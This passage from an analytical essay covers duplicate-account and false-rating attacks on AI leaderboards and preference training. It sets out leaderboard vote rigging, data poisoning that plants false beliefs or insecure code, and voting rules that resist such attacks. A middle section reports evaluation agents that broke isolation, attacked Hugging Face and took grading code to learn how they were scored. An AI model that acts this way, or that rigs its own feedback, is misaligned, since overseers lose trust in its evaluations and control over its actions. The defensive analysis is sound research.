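This attacker could help the favoured model only when it appeared in a comparison, which was rare, so casting the 381 votes took 24,000 interactions with the site and casting the 3,127 took 206,000. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker could do better by using every comparison, because the site calculates all the scores together and a vote between two other models can also change the favoured model's rank. Hundreds of these votes were enough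 to improve a model's position. In one demonstration, Phi-3-small rose 15 places with rigging, whereas about 27,000 ordinary new votes raised it by one.

False ratings can influence reward models indirectly in the same way. A single network scores all the answers, so a false rating of one pair can change the score of an answer the rater never saw.

### Close races

A ranking can depend on a handful of votes even when nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the most influential votes on several leaderboards and recalculated the scores without them. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller dataset, was much more stable, which they attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions. Leaderboards with AI judges were about as fragile overall as those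 with human voters, so replacing human raters with AI ones would not remove the problem.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, compared removing votes with reversing them and adding new ones. The table gives the number of changes they needed to replace the top model. They stopped searching once the changes reached 5% of the dataset.

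| Dataset | Votes | Reversed | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | none found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | none found |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | none found |

The last column applies to duplicate accounts, which can add ratings but cannot reverse or remove anyone else's. Adding ratings was the least effective change on every dataset in the table. On MT-bench, even adding about 167 votes did not change the leader, although the search was approximate and could have missed a combination of votes that would have changed it.

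Nine votes is far fewer than the hundreds in the January 2025 simulations because Oyarhoseini and colleagues had all the data and could choose both the models and the winner for each added vote. A visitor to the site cannot choose which models appear. When the researchers changed votes at random instead, the overall ranking hardly moved.

In one respect, a reward model is also less vulnerable than a leaderboard. If the top two models on a leaderboard are almost tied, a tiny change in their scores can swap them, but the same change in a reward model would hardly affect the language model trained with it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues tried a stricter test, in which one model overtakes another only if its score's margin of error lies entirely above the other's. Meeting this test took 13 times as many changes on average.

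### Voting limits and the price of an account

A platform can limit how often each account votes, but an attacker can respond by opening more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of votes or other interactions, $m$ is the number that the site allows per account, and $c_{\text{account}}$ and $c_{\text{action}}$ are the prices of an account and an interaction. The last term is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the favoured model, which the study estimates at about $440. The brackets round up the number of accounts.

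Without a limit on interactions per account, an attacker needs only one account, and the attack costs little more than the $440. With a limit of 100, the 206,000 interactions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would take 2,060 accounts, so how well the limit protects the ranking depends on the price of opening each account.

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, voting limits and checks for malicious users when the study appeared, and its developers worked with the researchers on further defences. By May 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* listed safeguards including a Google reCAPTCHA bot check on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and a delay before new rankings came out so that staff could deal with problems by hand. But an IP address identifies a network connection, not a person or an agent, so an agent with several connections would have a separate vote limit for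 each.

The study called authentication the most effective way to make accounts more expensive. In May 2025, the site was planning an optional login system. In October 2025, LMArena's *Terms of Use Agreement* still allowed people to use the site without an account, though they might not have access to every feature.

Arena's 2026 *FAQ* invites visitors to vote as many times as they like, though only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. By the same calculation, 100 extra wins would raise the score of a model with 1,000 votes by about 0.18 points, more than twice the increase for Llama 13B.

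Some sites look for duplicates directly. TTS Arena, which ranks speech models, searches for groups of accounts that share a connection or device fingerprint and all favour the same model. It then removes their votes and recalculates the ranking. This suggests that the operators take the threat seriously, but it isn't evidence that such groups are common.

### False feedback in training

Leaderboard studies measure changes in a ranking, so they cannot show how false ratings would affect a model trained on them. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly and showed that a single user's ratings can affect the trained model. Developers collect ratings from ordinary users as well as from paid annotators, and many assume that everyone else's ratings will outweigh any one user's. The paper's simulated user could only write prompts and rate the model's answers up or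 down.

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples, 200 of them from the attacker. One aim was to make the model treat an imaginary animal as real. It chose the false statement about the animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's results on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would not have noticed the attack.

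The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On the imaginary animal and the financial news, it usually fell back on its prior knowledge. In a preliminary experiment, even 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of answers. The exception was programming, where the model wrote insecure code in 60% of its solutions after the standard 200 false ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to make it contradict its prior knowledge.

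The training method also mattered. The main experiments used a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With DPO, which learns from comparisons between responses, the multiple-choice figure for the imaginary animal was only about 11%. The researchers did not test commercial systems, which may have safeguards they could not examine.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) had similarly limited success with comparisons. The researchers used DPO to train two models on a well-known preference dataset in which 10% of the pairs were false. The false pairs were meant to make the models criticise AI unprompted whenever a certain subject came up. This worked 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The models had learned to favour the false answers in the training pairs, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote themselves.

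### Does a larger dataset help?

Collecting more honest ratings would be a good defence if false ratings had to make up a fixed share of the data, but the evidence on whether they do seems contradictory. Hillel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of false ratings, not their share. With 100 false ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a theoretical result that an attacker who adds false comparisons must add them in proportion to the size of the dataset.

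Their own analysis suggests how both can be true. It concerns a simplified form of DPO in which the model's preference between two answers depends on a weighted sum of the answers' features. Each comparison pulls the model's parameters in some direction, and training settles where all the pulls cancel out. Reversing one comparison changes the total pull by at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a setting of the training method. Let $g^\dagger$ be the total pull of the original data at the point where the attacker wants the model to end up. To cancel it, the attacker must reverse at least

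$$|\mathcal{F}| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

comparisons. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the length of $g^\dagger$ is 20, for example, the minimum is 100. The same minimum applies to false comparisons that the attacker adds, because each of these also pulls by less than $2\beta$.

The size of $g^\dagger$ depends on what the attacker wants to change. In this simplified model, an honest comparison adds to it only if the attacker's change would alter the model's preference between those two answers. The only other contribution is a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model. An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour broadly would have to alter its preference in most of the honest comparisons, so the number of false ratings must grow with the dataset. If the attacker only wants the model to repeat one false claim about an obscure subject, 10,000 ratings on other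 subjects would add little to $g^\dagger$. Hillel and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result.

This is a problem for preference datasets in which most pairs have only one rater, because there are no honest ratings of the same pair to offset a false one.

The loss with delegated weights offers some protection, because it divides each account's weight among the comparisons it has judged. Suppose the 1,800 honest ratings in the experiment with Zephyr-7B came from 44 raters, who judged about 41 comparisons each, as in PRISM. An attacker who submits 200 false ratings from one account would have 10% of the total weight if the developer pooled the ratings, but only 1/45, or about 2%, under the weighted loss. With five accounts, the attacker would again have about 10%.

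Some training methods don't use raters. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several answers to the same question, and a fixed rule scores them, for instance by checking a mathematical result. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside preference labels for an attacker to falsify. It adds that if untrusted computers generate the answers, their owners can still corrupt the training. Such rules work only where software can check the answer, so they cannot replace raters on questions of taste or values.

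### Duplicates outside the laboratory

In the experiments above, researchers supplied the false ratings. Observed cases are a different kind of evidence, and for them it matters whether a person used software to create many accounts, an operator ran many copies of a model, or a model acted on its own initiative.

Most of the known cases involve people. When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared, Chatbot Arena's developers did not know of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, reports that researchers have found what they call the first documented case of large-scale bot interference in a formal public health consultation. Like an open rating platform, a consultation asks for the opinions of people whom the organisers may not know. The case is evidence that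 somebody was willing to automate opinions to influence a decision, but not that an AI model decided to do so.

One researcher registered about 500,000 accounts on Moltbook, a social network with 1.5 million AI agents but only about 17,000 identifiable owners. Registering an account is not the same as running an agent, though, and the Moltbook accounts were not rating answers to train a model. The figures show that duplicates can be easy to create, but they don't measure how often anyone has used them to falsify preference feedback.

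Operators also run many copies of a model for legitimate reasons, such as testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, examined the incident in its August 2026 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scored.

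A smaller episode that month came closer to interfering with feedback. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and obtained private grading code.

OpenAI had started all the agents in these incidents, so they had not duplicated themselves, and they interfered with a test of their abilities rather than with raters' preferences. Still, if 1,200 agents can coordinate when their developer is trying to keep them apart, a rating platform cannot assume that agents with separate accounts will judge independently. Coordinated agents could have the same effect as duplicates even if each had only one account and a different owner.

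In no published case does a model appear to have both created extra accounts on its own initiative and used them to rate answers for its own training. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because developers rarely publish their raters' identities and a successful duplicate would look like another rater who happened to agree with the others. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that none has occurred, and even weaker evidence that none will occur once models have more freedom to open accounts.

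## Can any rule that treats all accounts alike ignore duplicates?

Some rules ignore duplicates, but they must also ignore almost everything else about the vote. Suppose a rule treats all accounts alike and all answers alike, and never rewards anyone for opening a second account or for not voting. When raters disagree about two answers, the rule must choose between them by a fair coin toss, whether the split is 7 to 3 or 7,000 to 3.

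Researchers have found two main ways around this result, and both restore much of the majority's influence. One makes extra votes costly, but it works only if extra accounts stay expensive. The other adds votes for the status quo, but it works only if duplicates stay below a third of all accounts.

### The coin-flip theorem

The theorem combines three requirements. The first is false-name-proofness in the strong sense, which also covers extra votes that differ from one another. The second is participation, which means that no voter ever benefits from not voting. The third is neutrality, which means that the rule treats all alternatives the same, so swapping two answers on every ballot also swaps their chances of winning.

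Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every anonymous rule that meets all three requirements, including rules that use chance. Each voter ranks the alternatives, and the rule must work like this:

1. With some fixed probability $q$, it picks an alternative at random and ignores the votes.
2. Otherwise, it draws two alternatives at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same alternative of the two, that alternative wins.
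3. If the votes disagree about the pair, or nobody has voted, a fair coin decides between the two.

The designer can choose only $q$, and setting it to 0 gives the votes the most influence. Even then, if there are four answers and every rater ranks the same one first, that answer wins only half the time, because half the draws leave it out.

With two answers, a few steps are enough to show why the coin is unavoidable. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that A wins with $a$ votes for A and $b$ for B. If A already has a supporter, that supporter must not gain by voting again, so $P(a+1,b) \le P(a,b)$. But a new supporter of A must not lose by voting, so $P(a+1,b) \ge P(a,b)$. The two probabilities are therefore equal, and the same is true of extra votes for B. Removing the surplus votes one at a time gives

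$$P(7,3) = P(1,3) = P(1,1) = \tfrac12,$$

where the last step follows from neutrality.

If a rule treats all accounts alike and ignores duplicates, the only information it can use from a 7 to 3 vote is that each answer has at least one supporter. Suppose one answer is better and each of ten raters independently recognises it 70% of the time. A majority vote with a coin toss for ties picks the better answer about 90% of the time. The unanimity rule (the two-answer version with $q = 0$) picks it about 51% of the time, because all ten raters agree on the better answer in fewer than 3% of cases.

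The rule also gives a lot of power to an agent's first account. If 100 raters prefer A, A is certain to win, but a single vote for B lowers its chance to 50%. An agent can therefore block a consensus without duplicates.

Drawing one account at random and following its vote might keep more information, but Conitzer and Yokoo point out that it gives agents a reason to open more accounts, since each one adds a chance of being drawn. A would win a 7 to 3 vote 70% of the time. With five duplicates voting for B, B would win 8 times out of 15.

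### Giving up anonymity or neutrality

Conitzer considered only anonymous rules, but a platform can't avoid Conitzer's result by treating accounts differently if its rule satisfies false-name-proofness and participation. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that these two properties imply anonymity, and the proof holds even if false-name-proofness covers only identical extra votes. Suppose Ana votes and somebody adds a second account with the same preferences. By the argument above, the outcome stays the same. Deleting Ana's original account doesn't change the outcome either, because that account is now the duplicate. Ana's vote must therefore count the same under any name.

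The proof assumes that anybody can register under any unused name. For example, if a rule always follows rater 1 when rater 1 has an account, somebody else can register as rater 1 if that name is unused. The proof doesn't cover platforms that can reserve particular accounts for particular people. Similarly, Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation function that treats accounts symmetrically can withstand duplicates, while some asymmetric ones can, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts.

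Bonifacio and Fioravanti also proved that no deterministic rule can be false-name-proof, satisfy participation and be neutral if voters may rank the alternatives in any order. To see why with two answers, suppose one rater prefers A and another prefers B. Swapping A and B in their votes produces the same two votes from different people. An anonymous rule must then keep the same winner and a neutral rule must change it, so a deterministic rule cannot do both.

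If false-name-proofness covers only identical extra votes, a platform that drops the other requirements could, for example, count each distinct ranking once, however many accounts submit it. Suppose 60 raters rank A first, B second and C third, and an agent prefers C. The agent gains nothing by repeating its ranking. But if it submits both C-A-B and C-B-A, then C is first in two of the three distinct rankings.

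Dropping neutrality instead allows a deterministic rule that keeps A unless every vote is for B. Duplicates don't change the result, because extra votes for B cannot remove a vote against it, and one vote against B is already enough to keep A. But any single account can block B, and the sizes of the two camps still don't matter.

### Making extra votes costly

The theorem assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) instead suppose that an agent's first vote is free and each further vote costs at least $c$. They measure this cost on a scale where a win for the agent's preferred answer is worth 1 to the agent and a loss is worth 0. If winning is worth \$1,000 to an agent and an extra account costs \$1, then $c$ is 0.001.

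A majority vote is still vulnerable, because one more vote can turn a tie into a certain win. That raises the agent's chance by ½, so the agent will buy the vote if it costs less than ½. Wagman and Conitzer avoid this jump by letting the majority's chance rise gradually. If $a \ge b$ and both answers have votes, A wins with probability

$$P(a,b) = \min\{1,\ \tfrac12 + c(a-b)\}.$$

An answer that receives all the votes wins with certainty. After an agent's free vote, each extra vote raises its preferred answer's chance of winning by at most $c$, so the gain never exceeds the vote's cost. Wagman and Conitzer proved that no neutral rule that satisfies participation and removes the incentive for duplicates at this cost gives the majority's choice a better chance at any split of the votes.

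The table shows how often A would win. The last column uses a stricter version of the rule, for agents that share the cost of extra votes.

| Cost of an extra vote | 7 to 3 | 700 to 300 | 700 to 300, shared costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 100% | 100% | 62.7% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 100% | 54.2% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 100% | 50.8% |
| 0.001 | 50.4% | 90% | 50.1% |
| 0.0001 | 50.0% | 54% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

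For any fixed cost above 0, the probability that the rule selects the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Chance affects the result only when the margin is smaller than $1/(2c)$, and large electorates usually have larger margins. The number of voters needed depends on how divided they are. If 70% prefer A and $c$ is 0.001, about 1,250 voters are enough to make A's win certain. But if each voter is equally likely to prefer either answer, the margin among a million voters is still smaller than $1/(2c)$ about 38% of the time. If the cost fell to a tenth, the platform would need a hundred times as many voters to keep that figure the same.

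The platform also has to know what an account costs to open. Suppose it sets $c$ at 0.05 because opening an account takes a person some effort, but an AI agent can open one for 0.001. B has a 30% chance of winning the 7 to 3 vote. The agent can open 14 more accounts for a total of 0.014, which changes the vote to 17 to 7 for B and makes B certain to win. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost is solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that is supposed to be easier for people than for programs. It is therefore a poor basis for estimating what an account costs an AI agent.

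*Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (Wagman, 2009) extends the model to more general costs. For AI agents, the important case may be a large one-off cost followed by almost free accounts, since an agent that has automated registration can repeat it. Suppose the one-off cost is 0.1, and 9,999 raters prefer A while one agent prefers B. By paying 0.1, the agent can add 9,998 votes and reach a tie, which gives B a 50% chance. To make this unprofitable, the rule must give B at least a 40% chance when the agent votes only once. A can then win at most 60% of the time, however large its majority, unless the vote is unanimous.

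Agents that want the same result can also share the cost. If two agents prefer A and split the price of a duplicate, each pays $c/2$ but gets the full increase in A's chance. With $k$ supporters, an extra vote must therefore raise A's chance by no more than $c/k$, and the rule becomes

$$P(a,b) = \min\Big\{1,\ \tfrac12 + \sum_{k=b}^{a-1} \frac{c}{k}\Big\}.$$

In a large population split 70 to 30, the sum approaches $c\ln(7/3)$, or about $0.85c$. It does not keep growing with the number of voters, so the majority no longer becomes certain to win. If $c$ is 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of the population prefer A, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in the limit. This matters for AI raters because agents with different owners could easily have the same preferences if they run on the same model.

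A platform could keep accounts expensive by requiring a deposit for each one, but influence would then depend on wealth. Some blockchain organisations have tried to limit rich voters' power with rules such as giving each wallet votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A wallet with 100 tokens would get 10 votes, but its owner could get 100 votes by splitting the tokens among 100 wallets. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves that if splitting is free, voting power grows at least in proportion to wealth under any rule that gives some wallet a positive vote.

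*Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* assumes that some voters will use several identities and examines how to judge statistically whether the result is still correct. In its model, each voter independently draws a number of identities from a distribution, which the designer can influence with measures such as CAPTCHAs. A clear majority will usually survive if supporters of both answers duplicate themselves at about the same rate, but that condition doesn't hold when one agent has thousands of accounts on one side.

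### Adding votes for the status quo

Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that every vote should include the status quo as an option. If a town votes on where to build a hospital, for instance, people should be able to choose not to build one. Meir and colleagues use this option to protect against false voters. Their rule adds virtual votes for the status quo and then takes a majority, with ties going to the status quo.

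They judge rules by two properties. In its strictest form, safety means the rule never makes a change unless most genuine voters, including those who didn't vote, want it. Liveness means that if all the genuine voters who take part agree on a change, they can make it even if every false voter opposes it. A rule that never changed anything would be safe, so safety is useful only together with liveness.

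Suppose ten genuine raters all vote and an agent adds four duplicates. The rule adds four virtual votes for A, the status quo. The hardest case for safety is when the genuine raters split 5 to 5 and the duplicates vote for B. The count is then 9 to 9, so A stays. For liveness, suppose all ten genuine raters want B and the duplicates vote for A. B still wins by 10 to 8.

With five duplicates, safety requires five virtual votes. If all ten genuine raters want B, the count is then 10 to 10 and nothing changes, so the duplicates have a veto. In general, the rule needs as many virtual votes as there are duplicates, and the genuine raters must outnumber the duplicates and virtual votes combined. Duplicates must therefore make up less than a third of all accounts. In the earlier example, where an agent turned 7 to 3 into 7 to 8, the five duplicates make up exactly a third.

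The limit is lower if some genuine raters don't vote. Let $\sigma$ be the share of accounts that are false and $\mu$ the share that belong to genuine raters who don't vote. Meir and colleagues proved that the rule can be both safe and live exactly when

$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1,$$

and that no other rule can do better. If 40% of accounts belong to nonvoters, false accounts must stay below about 7%. If the genuine voters who take part are a random sample, the condition becomes $3\sigma + \mu < 1$, and the limit rises to 20%. If the passive raters delegate to people who share their opinion, they no longer count as absent, and the limit returns to a third.

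This is consistent with the coin-flip theorem because the rule is neither neutral nor false-name-proof. An extra vote can still change the result, and the rule guarantees only that a limited share of false votes cannot cause certain kinds of damage.

An agent that can create duplicates cheaply can exceed the share of false votes a rule is designed to withstand. Suppose 300 genuine raters prefer A by 210 to 90, and the platform adds one virtual vote for A for every four votes cast, enough to protect against a false share of up to 25%. An agent would need 121 duplicates to make B win without the virtual votes and 261 with them. Needing more than twice as many duplicates is a small obstacle if accounts are nearly free.

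More virtual votes would make the rule safer but would also make changes easier to block. If all 300 raters wanted B, an agent defending A would need 300 duplicates under a plain majority rule but only 180 with the virtual votes. Meir and colleagues suggest estimating the false share by sampling and using the estimate to choose the number of virtual votes. The estimate would need updating, because an agent could register more accounts after the sample.

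### Scores instead of winners

Voting theorems are about choosing a winner, whereas a reward model scores each answer. This difference matters little if every rater wants their preferred answer to lead by as much as possible. We can replace the probability $P(a,b)$ in the proof with A's lead. Extra votes for an answer that already has support must leave the lead unchanged, and by neutrality the lead must be 0 when each answer has one vote. A 7 to 3 vote would therefore produce a lead of 0 instead of 0.85, without a coin toss.

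A rater who thinks A is only slightly better may want it to lead by 0.5 points and consider any larger or smaller lead worse. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite earlier work that characterised false-name-proof rules for them. For example, a rule could choose the lead closest to 0 within the range that raters ask for. If they ask for leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the result is 0.2. If another rater prefers B, the result is 0. An agent's extra votes can only widen the range, which never brings the result closer to what the agent wants. But this rule is nearly as unresponsive as the coin, because one dissenter can still reduce any lead to 0.

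When many raters vote, a small cost per duplicate is a better deterrent for scores than for winners. Suppose an agent's benefit is proportional to its answer's share of the votes. In a 7 to 3 vote, a duplicate for B raises B's share from 30% to about 36%. With $n$ raters, one duplicate always gains less than $1/n$, so with 1,000 raters a cost of 0.001 is enough to deter it. The platform could then use the actual vote shares without flipping a coin. This protection is weak in ordinary preference datasets, where most pairs have only one rater. In a 1 to 1 vote, a duplicate raises its side's share from a half to two thirds.

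The theorems also deal with only one election at a time, which leaves a gap for datasets like these. Under the unanimity rule, if only one rater judges a pair, that rater's vote decides it. An agent with 50 accounts could use each one to judge a different pair, and would decide all 50 if no one else rated them. It would never vote twice in the same election, so a guarantee against double voting wouldn't apply.

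The status-quo rule also works for scores if the platform has a separate value from each rater. Meir and colleagues add virtual votes at the status quo and take the median, with the same limits as before. Suppose seven genuine raters score a feature of an answer from 1 to 7, one at each value, so their median is 4, and the status quo is 0. Three duplicates report 100, and the rule adds three virtual votes at 0. The median of all 13 values is 4. If the duplicates report −100 instead, the median is 1. Both results lie between the status quo and the genuine raters' median, as safety requires for values on a line. With a fourth duplicate at −100 and a fourth virtual vote, the result is 0 even if all seven genuine raters report 7.

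Virtual votes would fit the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which takes medians of values fitted to each rater's comparisons. They show that a rater cannot gain by reversing the sign of a value, for example by pretending to dislike a feature they like. Virtual votes would also give the method some protection against duplicates.

Virtual votes are less effective in ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, where they dilute the false votes without cancelling them, because the fit depends on proportions and not on a median. In the example with five duplicates, the vote is 7 to 8 and B leads by 0.13. If the status quo is that the two answers are equally good, the platform splits five virtual votes equally between them. The count becomes 9.5 to 10.5, and B still leads by 0.10.

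### What the status quo would be in training

A pair of new answers has no obvious status quo, as an election usually does. If the platform declared one answer the default, it would give that answer extra votes for no good reason. It could instead treat "no preference" as the default, like the option of building no hospital, and ignore a comparison unless enough raters agreed. This would keep out weakly supported changes but also discard most pairs with a single rater.

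Another candidate is the previous reward model. For each pair, the virtual raters would repeat the lead the old model gave, and new ratings would have to outweigh their votes. Shapiro and Talmon describe a status quo that changes over time, and here each accepted reward model would become the default for the next round. If duplicates got past the safeguards once, the virtual votes would then make the false result harder to correct.

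The language model itself could also serve as the status quo. Training usually penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, which already favours its existing behaviour. However, this penalty doesn't depend on how many ratings are likely to be false, so it has no equivalent of the one-third limit. It also slows down honest corrections. If the current model has a harmful habit, an agent that benefits from it only has to prevent change, and virtual votes for the current model make that easier.

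In the first round of training, the platform has no earlier reward model to fall back on. It could build one from the ratings of people whose identities it has checked, but those people's accounts would then count for more than everyone else's.

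## Do duplicates stop mattering if only trusted raters start with a vote?

Duplicates stop mattering only if honest raters never delegate to them. The Random Walk Rule splits delegated votes, and a platform can modify it so that only raters whose identity it has verified start with a vote. Other accounts gain weight only when somebody delegates to them. An agent could then open a thousand accounts without gaining a thousand votes, but it could still benefit from getting verified raters to delegate to several of its accounts instead of one.

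### Starting with 1 or 0

Let $b_v$ be the starting weight of account $v$, which is 1 if the platform has verified the rater and 0 otherwise. The voting weight of a casting voter $s$ becomes

$$w(s) = b_s + \sum_v b_v A_{v,s}.$$

The share $A_{v,s}$ is still the probability that a token starting at $v$ ends at $s$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards 0. If every $b_v$ is 1, this is the original rule.

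In the earlier example, seven raters prefer A and three, including an AI agent, prefer B. Suppose the platform has verified all ten. If the agent opens five more accounts and votes for B with each, the new accounts have a weight of 0, so A still wins by 7 to 3 and its fitted lead stays at 0.85. The duplicates can't help B by delegating either, since they have no votes to pass on.

Unverified accounts can still take part. If Ana is verified and delegates to an unverified AI rater, that rater votes with a weight of 1. This lets a platform use AI raters without deciding for itself how much each should count.

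The modified rule is still confluent because the shares haven't changed. It is also still copy-robust, because the proof by Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin works when the platform multiplies each share by a starting weight. But the rule is no longer anonymous, because swapping a verified account with an unverified one can change the result.

### Following a vote to its first arrival

The following bound is derived from the definition of the rule and is not a published theorem. It assumes that none of the agent's duplicates are verified and that honest raters, meaning everyone whose account the agent does not control, may list the agent's original account but never a duplicate.

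1. A token that starts at an honest rater can reach the agent's accounts only through the original, because no honest rater has an arrow to a duplicate.
2. Until the token first arrives at the original, it follows only the arrows of honest raters. The agent cannot change these, so the probability $h_v$ that a token from $v$ ever arrives is the same however many duplicates there are.
3. If the original votes directly, every token that arrives stays there.
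4. If the original delegates, a token that arrives may move on to a duplicate or back to an honest rater. It still ends in only one place, so the agent's accounts together cannot keep more tokens than arrived.

If $o$ is the original account, the total weight $W$ of all the agent's accounts therefore satisfies

$$W \le b_o + \sum_{v \text{ honest}} b_v h_v,$$

where the sum covers honest raters who delegate. The right-hand side is what the original gets by voting directly. The inequality holds for every value of $\varepsilon$, so it also holds in the limit.

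Before the walk begins, the rule removes accounts that cannot reach a casting voter. The agent cannot gain honest votes by using this step to change the honest raters' arrows. If the original can reach a casting voter, the rule removes the same honest raters as it would if the original voted directly. If the original cannot reach one, the rule removes it too, and the agent gets no honest votes.

Suppose Ana ranks the agent's original account and Cleo equally, and Cleo votes. Ana's token goes to each with probability ½. If the original votes, it receives half of Ana's vote. If it instead delegates equally to ten duplicates that vote, each receives a twentieth, so the agent still gets half. The agent could also have the original rank Ana first and a duplicate second. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the original almost always returns the token to Ana, who again sends it to Cleo with probability ½.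 In the limit, Cleo gets Ana's whole vote.

The argument also works if honest raters list several of the agent's accounts. We follow each token until it first reaches any of them. The agent cannot do better than having all the listed accounts vote directly, and it gains nothing from any number of unlisted duplicates behind them.

### When raters list the duplicates

The agent gains once its duplicates appear on honest raters' lists. Suppose Ana ranks the original, $k$ duplicates and Cleo equally, and all of them vote. The token is equally likely to go to each of the $k+2$ accounts, so the agent's side receives

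$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

of Ana's vote. This is a half without duplicates and six sevenths with five. If 30 verified raters all have the same list, the five duplicates raise the agent's share of their votes from 15 to almost 26 and leave Cleo with about 4. Still, the agent can never get more than the 30 votes these raters have.

Ranking delegates without ties doesn't solve the problem. If Ana lists Cleo first, a duplicate second and Dan third, the duplicate gets nothing while Cleo votes, but it gets Ana's whole vote if Cleo abstains. Without the duplicate, that vote would have gone to Dan. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin suggest letting voters say how to divide their vote among delegates of equal rank. If Ana reserves half for Cleo, the agent's accounts can share only the other half, but Ana has to know that Cleo needs this protection.

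Few people would knowingly list six accounts that belong to the same agent, but software might if a platform suggests delegates or an AI assistant fills in the list. An obvious way to choose delegates is to look for accounts that have agreed with the rater in the past. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes Credence, a file-sharing system in which users give high ratings to others with similar voting records. If duplicates copy the original's judgements, they match a rater exactly as well as the original does. A tool that lists the ten best matches could then fill all ten places with one agent's accounts and leave Cleo out.

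An agent could also win trust for each account separately. Suppose 60 verified raters each delegate to one of ten accounts whose judgements seem equally good. If one of the ten belongs to an agent, the agent can expect 6 votes. If it opens ten more accounts that judge just as well, it has 11 of the 20 and can expect 33 votes. No rater has listed more than one of its accounts, so no single list looks suspicious. Building eleven good records would take a person a lot of work, but an AI agent can run the same model in every account.

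The accounts could earn this trust on comparisons the agent doesn't care about, then vote together on the ones it does. Tran and colleagues saw a similar danger in rewarding good votes, so their system, SumUp, only penalises bad ones. Somebody has to recognise a bad vote before it can be penalised, which is easier when the vote is about a corrupted file than when it is about a matter of taste.

### Trust that can be copied

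Trusted starting accounts have a long history in file-sharing networks, where users need to know whose files are safe to download. In EigenTrust, an algorithm by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, users rate those they have downloaded from, and the ratings of trusted users count for more. The algorithm updates everyone's trust repeatedly using

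$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T} t^{(k)} + a\,p.$$

The vector $t^{(k)}$ contains each user's trust after $k$ rounds, and the matrix $C$ contains each user's ratings, scaled to add up to 1. The vector $p$ divides one unit of trust among a few "pre-trusted" users, such as the network's designers. This is again a random walk, in which the walker follows a rating at each step, except that with probability $a$ it jumps to a pre-trusted user. Without the jumps, a group of malicious users who rated only one another highly could trap the walker. In simulations, the algorithm greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when up to 70% of users belonged to such a group.

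Some accounts must start with more trust than others because an attacker could open a duplicate of every account in a network and give the duplicates the same links to one another. Any rule that ignores names would then have to give each duplicate the same score as the account it imitates. This fits the finding in Cheng and Friedman's *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005) that only asymmetric reputation systems, which do not ignore names, can withstand duplicates. The modified rule is asymmetric because only verified raters start with a vote, and an imitation of the network would contain none.

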